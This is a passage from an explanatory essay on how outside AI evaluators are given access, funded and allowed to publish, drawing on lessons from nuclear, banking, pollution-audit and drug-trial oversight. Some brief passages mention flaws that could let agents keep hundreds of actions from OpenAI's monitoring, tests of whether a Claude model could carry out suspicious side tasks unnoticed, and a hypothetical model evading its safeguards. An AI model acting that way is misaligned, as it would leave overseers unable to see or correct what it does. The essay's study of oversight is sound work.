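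Trade secrets are harder to protect. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as a large set of training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as a better training method. A developer can protect the first kind by limiting how much data an evaluator can export. Export limits don't protect the second kind, because an evaluator can remember it, so developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements. Apollo suggests starting with access to an old training run, or to only the data between two similar checkpoints that behave differently.

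Developers worry most about evaluators who also work with their rivals. Reuters reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might protect secrets, but would also discourage employees from speaking freely. If METR could work inside only one company at a time, the others would have to find another evaluator in a small field, and METR would lose the chance to compare them. METR would also have more to lose by upsetting the one company giving it access.

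Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outside assessments can't replace internal teams that have deep knowledge of their own systems. The Hugging Face investigators needed some of that knowledge, so they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

### When access becomes something to lose

An evaluator that tests a public product from its own office can criticise the developer and keep working, but one partway through a project at the company depends on the developer's continuing goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Deep access also puts material in an evaluator's report that the developer has a legitimate reason to remove.

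A second project at OpenAI that summer shows how this can work. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

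OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, where they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, they could independently disclose redactions. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern. There are good reasons to keep the details of security flaws private, but they don't clearly justify hiding the fact that a summary was redacted.

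Shallower access would reduce this dependence, but the evaluators would probably not have found the flaws with it. A developer could instead agree on the terms of access before work begins and promise not to withdraw access because of an unwelcome finding. Evaluators without special access could also keep testing the public product, since they have little to lose by contradicting the embedded team. In November, OpenAI promised its four assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, according to ITPro. However, evaluators under contract still depend on the company for their next contract.

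### Inspectors who don't need permission

American law removes this kind of dependence for two groups of inspectors who work on site at the companies they oversee. Nuclear plant operators organise peer reviews among themselves, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations resident inspectors at the plants. Federal regulations require a plant to give these inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. If the inspectors find a serious danger, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

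The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law, its examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. An AI evaluator has neither power, so it depends on employees' willingness to talk and on the developer's account of which records exist.

Regulators also try to stop inspectors from growing too close to the companies they inspect, which economists consider a form of regulatory capture. The NRC has traditionally limited a resident inspector to seven years at one plant, and the Comptroller's office has rotated the heads of its large-bank teams about every five years. Senior bank examiners must normally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined.

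These rules haven't eliminated deference. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone an inspection that would probably have found the damage sooner. Its inspector general later concluded that the decision had been strongly influenced by a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The plant had resident inspectors throughout, but senior NRC officials elsewhere had agreed to the delay.

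After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors were too deferential to the banks. The supervisors had strong legal powers, so a lack of access can't be the whole explanation.

Both inquiries followed a failure, so they don't show how often resident inspectors catch problems or whether rotation makes them tougher. But they suggest that a legal right of entry and independence of judgement need separate protection. AI evaluators would struggle to copy the rotation rules because their organisations are small and an evaluator who has spent a year learning one company's systems is hard to replace.

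## Money: who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Nuclear plants and banks largely pay for their own inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the banks it supervises. But a developer that hires an AI evaluator can often choose the evaluator, negotiate the fee and stop paying after a bad report, none of which a nuclear plant can do with its resident inspector.

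Payment is therefore only one of four levers through which money can influence an evaluation:

- Payment. Somebody has to cover the evaluator's costs, whether that is the developer, a donor, a government or an insurer.
- Selection. Somebody decides which evaluator gets the work.
- Dependence on findings. A fee may depend on the result or, more often, the evaluator may expect a harsh report to cost it the next contract.
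- Other business. The evaluator may also sell to the developer, buy from it or own its shares.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it in other ways. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide, but METR still needed Anthropic's consent to test the model before release.

### How honest evaluators can become lenient

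A developer can encourage gentler reports without bribes or threats by rehiring its evaluator more often after favourable ones. Suppose it rehires the evaluator 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after a harsh one. An evaluator that always reports favourably can expect nine further jobs (0.9 / 0.1). If it honestly writes one harsh report now and only favourable ones afterwards, it can expect five (0.5 × 10), four fewer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask whether its business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

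This pressure matters most where the evidence leaves room for judgement. An evaluator that wants to keep a client can choose the most favourable of several defensible interpretations and sincerely believe it is the right one.

A developer can also get a favourable report by shopping around, even if every evaluator judges honestly. Suppose five competent evaluators each have a 30% chance, independently, of judging a borderline model acceptable. A developer that commits to one in advance has a 30% chance of a favourable verdict. If it can find out what all five think before hiring one, its chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). Over the years, lenient evaluators will also win more of the work, and strict ones may leave the business.

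American lenders have even been able to choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its regulator from the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier to deal with. Congress abolished the thrift office after the financial crisis.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how it matters who pays and who chooses the evaluator comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which measured its air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board.

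The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

The audits were nevertheless suspiciously cheap. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500), while a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. A longer report on the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

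Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 of these under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, which had to accept it.
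2. Central payment of a fixed fee. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from a pool of money raised for the study. This covered a full set of measurements and left a modest profit.
3. Re-checks. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same spot in the factory.
4. Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

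The researchers also arranged re-checks at some factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors, to compare the two systems.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just within it. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of re-check readings. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate the bias. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' chimney readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-check readings.

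Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In Gujarat, changing the incentives was enough to make the same firms much more truthful. This is encouraging, because Max Bazerman and other researchers had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

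About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. Accurate reports would have had less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

In a parallel experiment, the board's inspectors visited some factories 3.1 times a year and others 1.4 times. Pollution was an estimated 0.10 standard deviations lower at the factories visited more often, but the difference could be due to chance. The margin of error also includes an effect as large as the audit reform's, so this is only weak evidence that extra visits reduce pollution less than better audits do.

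Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the audit reform worked, because every factory under the new rules got every part. They think the parts depended on each other. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop a factory from paying its auditor on the side. Re-checks alone would be a weak deterrent if factories could still reward a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. They found signs that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at once, so there was no comparison group.

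The experiment has limits as a model for AI. An engineering college can measure emissions from the same chimney again and compare the two readings, but two evaluators testing for deception might reasonably use different scenarios. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, about as many as there are AI evaluators of every kind worldwide. The re-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint if the developer gave it the same access.

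### Bond ratings, company audits and drug trials

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

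While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase occurred only where S&P had a stronger conflict of interest, on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general correction of overly strict ratings wouldn't explain that pattern. The study can't show whether payment or repeat business caused the rise, since S&P began to depend on issuers for both at once.

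Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had a different conflict of interest in auditing Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case as a warning that financial dependence undermines oversight.

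The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have managed without it. The Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained about him and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids the auditors of listed companies to sell those clients several other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must hire the auditor and approve its pay. The lead audit partner must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the firm can stay. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had supported making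 companies change audit firms periodically, but Duflo and colleagues note that the act left this out. The act also left companies paying their own auditors.

Research on drug trials suggests that a report's methods may not reveal its bias. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did no worse on standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment.

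Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work. Sponsors can also influence a result before a trial begins, for example by comparing their drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. An AI developer could similarly influence a result by choosing which evaluator to fund and what that evaluator tests.

### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

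Anthropic both chose and pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, whose Faculty business it hired in September 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group in December 2025 and announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its parent company, Accenture, would have to explain to clients why it had been recommending the product.

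These ties clearly break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business with frontier companies.

There is still a case for Accenture. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would bring in about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small nonprofit would find it much harder to lose a client of that size. Accenture also has a reason of its own to find faults, because its clients would suffer if Claude misbehaved in their systems. But the important measure is how much Faculty, and the executives who oversee it, would lose if Anthropic took its business elsewhere, and Andersen's experience shows that the parent company's size is a poor substitute for it.

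ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A second evaluator at Anthropic might notice if the first was too lenient. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic, but could also give it a reason to seek a reputation for being easy to work with.

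According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is important and urgent, and that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June. Anthropic has been open about the weakness of paying its own evaluator, so readers can discount Accenture's findings, but this openness does not change Accenture's incentives.

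### Evaluators that take no fees

According to its website, METR takes no fees from AI companies but uses free model access and tokens from them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that AI companies had given the organisation computing credits.

METR can't test a company's model without using it, so free tokens for that purpose are hardly a gift. Free tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to income because they save it money. METR could probably afford to pay for some of these tokens itself. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident valued their free model use at about $400,000, which is small compared with the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. Access to unreleased models probably gives developers more influence than the tokens do, since donations can't replace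 it.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work rather than refuse fees. If they all worked for nothing, only those with generous donors could take part, and the companies whose models make the work necessary would get it free. Gujarat's auditors did poor work when their fees were too low and improved when they received a higher fee that the factories couldn't control.

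Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In November 2024, the AI research nonprofit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch revealed on 20 December that OpenAI had supported the test's creation, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). That day, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known it was involved.

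Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said Epoch had made a mistake. He thought it should have negotiated harder over its contract, which had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch would check results on a set OpenAI hadn't seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

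In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, Epoch had changed the set of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. But people had good reason to want an independent test, and for six weeks they hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. Epoch couldn't fix this with a better conflict-of-interest policy while its contract kept its funder secret.

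### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Epoch's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman sees the staff moves he traces as part of a wider pattern in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up organisations claiming to be independent evaluators. He asks whether putting a nonprofit between an evaluator and the companies removes the companies' influence.

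Not all of his factual claims are equally strong:

- Some donors to AI safety work have invested in AI companies. This is true of at least two prominent donors. Besides Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and funds AI safety research.
- Staff move between companies, charities and evaluators. This is also true, and METR's founder came from OpenAI. But one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce, connects two evaluators rather than an evaluator and a company.
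- The charities "spool up" evaluators. This is too strong as a general claim. Beth Barnes began METR's work at an existing research nonprofit, and giving money to an organisation is different from creating it.

Bak-Coleman also made an interactive graph of these connections. He says that it isn't exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it, and he asks readers to report errors. It's worth checking the source for a particular connection before relying on it.

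David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. In reply, METR points to its ban on company money. In *Why donate?*, it describes independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate.

According to its fundraising page, METR's ban on donations from developers' employees also covers gifts made at their direction, so an employee can't avoid it by telling a charitable fund to give the money. The page doesn't mention investors, so someone who owns a large stake in Anthropic but doesn't work there could apparently donate. Bak-Coleman is concerned about this kind of tie. METR could answer more of his criticism by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether they hold stakes in AI companies.

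Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. After such a transfer, the donor no longer gets richer when the company's shares rise. But the charity has more to give away, so an evaluator that depends on its grants could still benefit.

It is less clear which way donors' money would bias an evaluator. Donors may want lenient reports, as Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies suggests, but many of them give because they fear AI and might prefer alarming ones. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could also benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. One could look for such effects by having evaluators with different funders test the same model and checking whether their conclusions differ in the direction their funders would prefer.

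### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, this would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Evaluators would also have to rotate after a set period.

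Their fund would change payment and selection together, while other remedies change less:

| Remedy | What it changes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Payment, and selection if the fund chooses the evaluator | Developers may influence the fund together |
| Random assignment | Selection, and the hope of repeat custom | Few evaluators are qualified for each risk |
| Public funding | Payment, and sometimes selection | The evaluator depends on politicians for its budget |
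| Insurers choose or approve evaluators | Selection, and sometimes payment | Insurers care mainly about losses they would have to cover |
| Fee due in advance | Dependence of the current fee on findings | The next contract may still depend on them |
| Ban on other business | Other business | The developer still chooses and pays |

A pooled levy prevents a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with its own money. But developers might all prefer lenient evaluators, and they could choose them if they controlled the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with input from industry and civil society. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should get it started, so the nonprofit's independence would depend heavily on how its board is appointed.

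American accounting offers a precedent with more public control. Sarbanes–Oxley created a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies and, later, brokers. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so the companies pay without deciding how to spend the money. Duflo and colleagues suggest funding Gujarat's central pool in a similar way, by charging the factories.

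Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but only if there were several to draw from. The assigning body could keep a list for each type of risk and remove any evaluator with a conflict of interest. For biology, the list might have only a few names. Developers would also have to give access to evaluators they had never vetted, so every organisation on the list would need to meet strong security standards.

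Public funding would help most with work that no developer wants to buy. However, a government that wants to attract AI investment might cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrasses a big company. Public funding is different from public licensing. Fathom has proposed that governments license private organisations to verify AI companies' safety. Andrew Freedman, its head, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators dependent on the companies' money might start "rubber-stamping". His fear is reasonable, but a licence alone wouldn't prevent rubber-stamping. Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and many filed false reports for the factories that hired them.

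Insurers have an unusual advantage as customers for an evaluation, because they lose money if it is too favourable. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluations. This would first require clear liability laws, since a developer that can't be held responsible for harm has little reason to buy cover. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the risk. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

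The simplest of these changes is to charge the fee in advance. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment, according to Duflo and colleagues. An AI evaluator could put the same term in its next contract, but it would still have a reason to please the developer, because it would want to be hired again. Copying Gujarat's full package would take more authority, because someone would have to make every developer pay into the pool, assign the evaluators and pay others to repeat some of the tests.

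## The right to publish, and protection from retaliation

A developer may control an evaluator's report through a confidentiality agreement, even if someone else chooses and pays the evaluator. Evaluators normally sign one before they see an unreleased model, and it determines who can remove parts of the report or stop its publication. Even with a contract that protects the right to publish, an evaluator that expects retaliation for an unwelcome report may soften it without being asked.

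### Five powers over a report

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents misses one in five of their harmful actions. What the public learns depends on the powers the contract gives the developer. The table ranks these powers by how much they allow the developer to hide.

| Power | What it can hide | What readers learn in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | Everything, possibly including the fact that a test took place | Nothing, if the developer refuses |
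| Redaction, with a ban on mentioning it | Anything in the listed categories, and the fact that it is missing | The monitoring "could be improved" |
| Redaction, with a notice | Anything in the listed categories | The same, plus a warning that the developer removed the failure rate |
| Delay for repairs | Everything, but only until the deadline | The failure rate, some weeks later |
| Advance review | Nothing, if the evaluator can reject the comments | The failure rate, perhaps with the developer's reply |

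A ban on mentioning redactions doesn't itself remove any findings, but it makes every other cut harder to notice. The ranking also depends on the contract's exact wording. A right to redact "confidential information" is close to a veto if the contract defines everything the evaluator saw as confidential. A right to delay publication is also a veto if it has no deadline, and even a short delay matters if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

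OpenAI had the strongest of these powers over the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote in METR's report, the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material but not interfere with METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR was free to publish only the parts based on public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

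There is no sign that OpenAI abused this right. But an informal understanding is less useful once the two sides fall out, which is when the contract matters most. Two well-documented cases in medicine show how a sponsor can use its contract when it dislikes a result.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

Betty Dong was a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, the leading brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, agreed to pay about $250,000 for her to compare Synthroid with cheaper products. The company hoped to show that Synthroid was better. Dong signed a contract that barred her from publishing the data without the company's written consent.

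She gave 22 women each of four products in turn, for six weeks at a time, and measured the hormones in their blood. The products were bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbed them to the same extent and at about the same rate, so most patients could switch to a cheaper one. The trial ended in 1990 and was published in 1997, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of cases in which medical findings went unreported.

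Boots, a British company that by then owned Synthroid, criticised the study's design and analysis and complained to the university about how Dong had run it. The university investigated and found only minor problems. The medical journal *JAMA* peer-reviewed the paper and scheduled it for January 1995. Less than two weeks before publication, Dong withdrew it. Boots had invoked the consent clause, and the university's lawyers had told her and her co-authors that they would have to defend themselves if the company sued.

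Boots also had the data, and a team working with the company published a reanalysis that reached the opposite conclusion. For a time, doctors could read the sponsor's interpretation but not the investigator's. The Wall Street Journal revealed the dispute in 1996. The company that had since bought Boots's drug business then stopped blocking publication under pressure from the FDA, and *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997.

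Dong and her co-authors estimated that switching to the cheaper products would save American patients $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27-month delay in publication cost patients up to $800 million, some 3,000 times the cost of the study. This is an upper limit because it assumes that everyone would have switched at once. Even so, sums this large help explain why a sponsor might fight hard over a publication clause.

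Boots could have raised its scientific objections in a letter to the journal, as critics of a published paper normally do. It needed the consent clause only to keep other scientists from weighing those objections against the data.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Patients in the Dong case lost money, but Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, believed that her patients could die. She treated people with thalassaemia, an inherited disease that requires regular blood transfusions. The transfusions overload the body with iron, which can eventually damage the heart and liver. She was testing deferiprone, a pill that removes iron, in trials partly funded by the Canadian drug company Apotex. One contract, signed in 1993, gave Apotex control over what she disclosed during the trial and for a year afterwards.

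By early 1996 Olivieri had concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. She took the matter to the hospital's research ethics board, which told her to inform the patients. In May Apotex ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed the risk. She told the patients and the regulators anyway. In 1997 she came to believe that the drug was also worsening liver scarring, and she published both findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998.

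The hospital gave Olivieri little effective help against Apotex, and in January 1999 it removed her as head of her clinical programme. It reversed that decision within weeks, after senior scientists from abroad intervened. The University of Toronto was discussing a large donation from Apotex at the time, so the company's influence over her employers went well beyond the fees for the trials.

Two inquiries disagreed about Olivieri's conduct. A review commissioned by the hospital in 1998 faulted her for failing to report the liver risk promptly to the ethics board. In *The Olivieri Report* (2001), Thompson, Baird and Downie rejected that criticism and found that neither the hospital nor the university had supported her properly. The Canadian Association of University Teachers, which had an interest in defending academic freedom, had commissioned their inquiry. But Ontario's medical regulator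 also investigated a complaint against her and cleared her in 2001.

The scientific question is less settled, as other researchers disputed the liver finding. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999, and the FDA did so in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was not working well enough. Olivieri may therefore have overestimated the danger. Even if she did, the threat was unjustified, because patients were deciding whether to keep taking the drug and needed to know that the doctor running the trial was worried about it.

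A year of secrecy was too long for these patients, who took the drug every day. Any confidentiality clause therefore needs an exception for urgent danger, and AI evaluators may need one too. If an evaluator discovers midway through a project that a model already in use inside the company is evading its safeguards, it should be able to tell the company's board or a regulator that day, whatever the contract says about the final report.

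### Clauses that medical schools refused

The University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals later prohibited research contracts that let a sponsor suppress or censor results, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. Most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies on this, which usually let a sponsor delay publication by less than six months, and only to remove its own confidential information and prepare patent applications.

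In *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) asked administrators in the contract offices of 122 American medical schools which clauses they would accept. Of the 107 offices that took part, more than 85% would refuse to let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether the results should be published.

They agreed much less about quieter forms of control:

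| The sponsor may… | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the first draft | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Insert its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Stop investigators sharing data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A sponsor that writes the first draft can decide which result comes first and how worrying it sounds, even if the investigators keep the final say. The survey also covers only what administrators said they would sign. Signing a contract didn't prevent every dispute, as 17 per cent of the administrators reported at least one in the previous year over control of data or access to it.

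Most of these schools would have refused the approval right that METR accepted for Sol. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, because a medical investigator collects the data in her own clinic, while an AI evaluator works with the developer's secrets. This difference justifies letting a developer remove its secrets from the report, but not letting it block a conclusion.

Medical schools could also refuse because they didn't depend on any one sponsor, but sponsors had alternatives too. Bodenheimer (2000), in *Uneasy Alliance*, reported that academic centres' share of industry spending on clinical trials fell from 80% in 1991 to 40% in 1998, as companies moved work to commercial contractors. Speed and cost explain much of that shift, but an AI evaluator that insists on publishing could also lose work to one that doesn't. A shared minimum, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, makes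 it harder for developers to get weaker terms by switching evaluators.

Policies of this kind don't stop researchers from censoring themselves. *Industry-University Collaborations* cites a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% of whom had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% had done so to slow the spread of undesired results, which is about one in 18 of all the scientists surveyed. That figure includes both delays that sponsors imposed and delays that came from scientists' own reluctance.

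### What a redaction notice can tell a reader

A redaction notice is a public statement that material has been removed from a report, with an explanation of how the removal affects the conclusions. If developers can hide their cuts, readers have to be suspicious of every report. Suppose developers remove an important finding from 20 of every 100 reports. Without notices, a reader should assume that any given report has a one in five chance of missing an important finding. With honest notices, the reader can trust the 80 intact reports and ask questions about the other 20. The notices therefore help developers that have nothing to hide. They also discourage unnecessary cuts, because the public will know that each cut was made.

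Notices vary in detail. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online discussion: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. The notice on the Hugging Face report, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, refers only to information "important to our conclusions", so readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

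An outsider who has read the full text can assess whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its own report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's five redactions on four criteria: what kind of material was removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether it was relevant to any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

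Anthropic attributed four of the cuts to intellectual property. METR thought those labels broadly appropriate, though one passage contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth cut to public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and taught the public little about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR's assessment is a much better check than a developer's own notice about its cuts.

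A list of redactions doesn't reveal information that was never in the report. Anthropic told METR privately that one of Anthropic's experiments, on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. Anthropic's report didn't include this information, so readers know about it only because METR mentioned it. METR says it did not assess whether the report should have included the other information Anthropic shared privately.

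A notice that material was withheld also doesn't show how serious that material is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from a later risk report. Claude had read the passage and judged that the incident was important and that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Claude is Anthropic's own model, which makes it an odd choice of reviewer, though this assessment didn't favor the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so. Readers know that an important incident is missing but can only press for more disclosure.

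### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood had weaker publication terms for their summer pilot at OpenAI, which produced a 61-page report for the company and a broad summary for the public. The Straits Times reports that they could not independently disclose any redactions OpenAI made to the summary.

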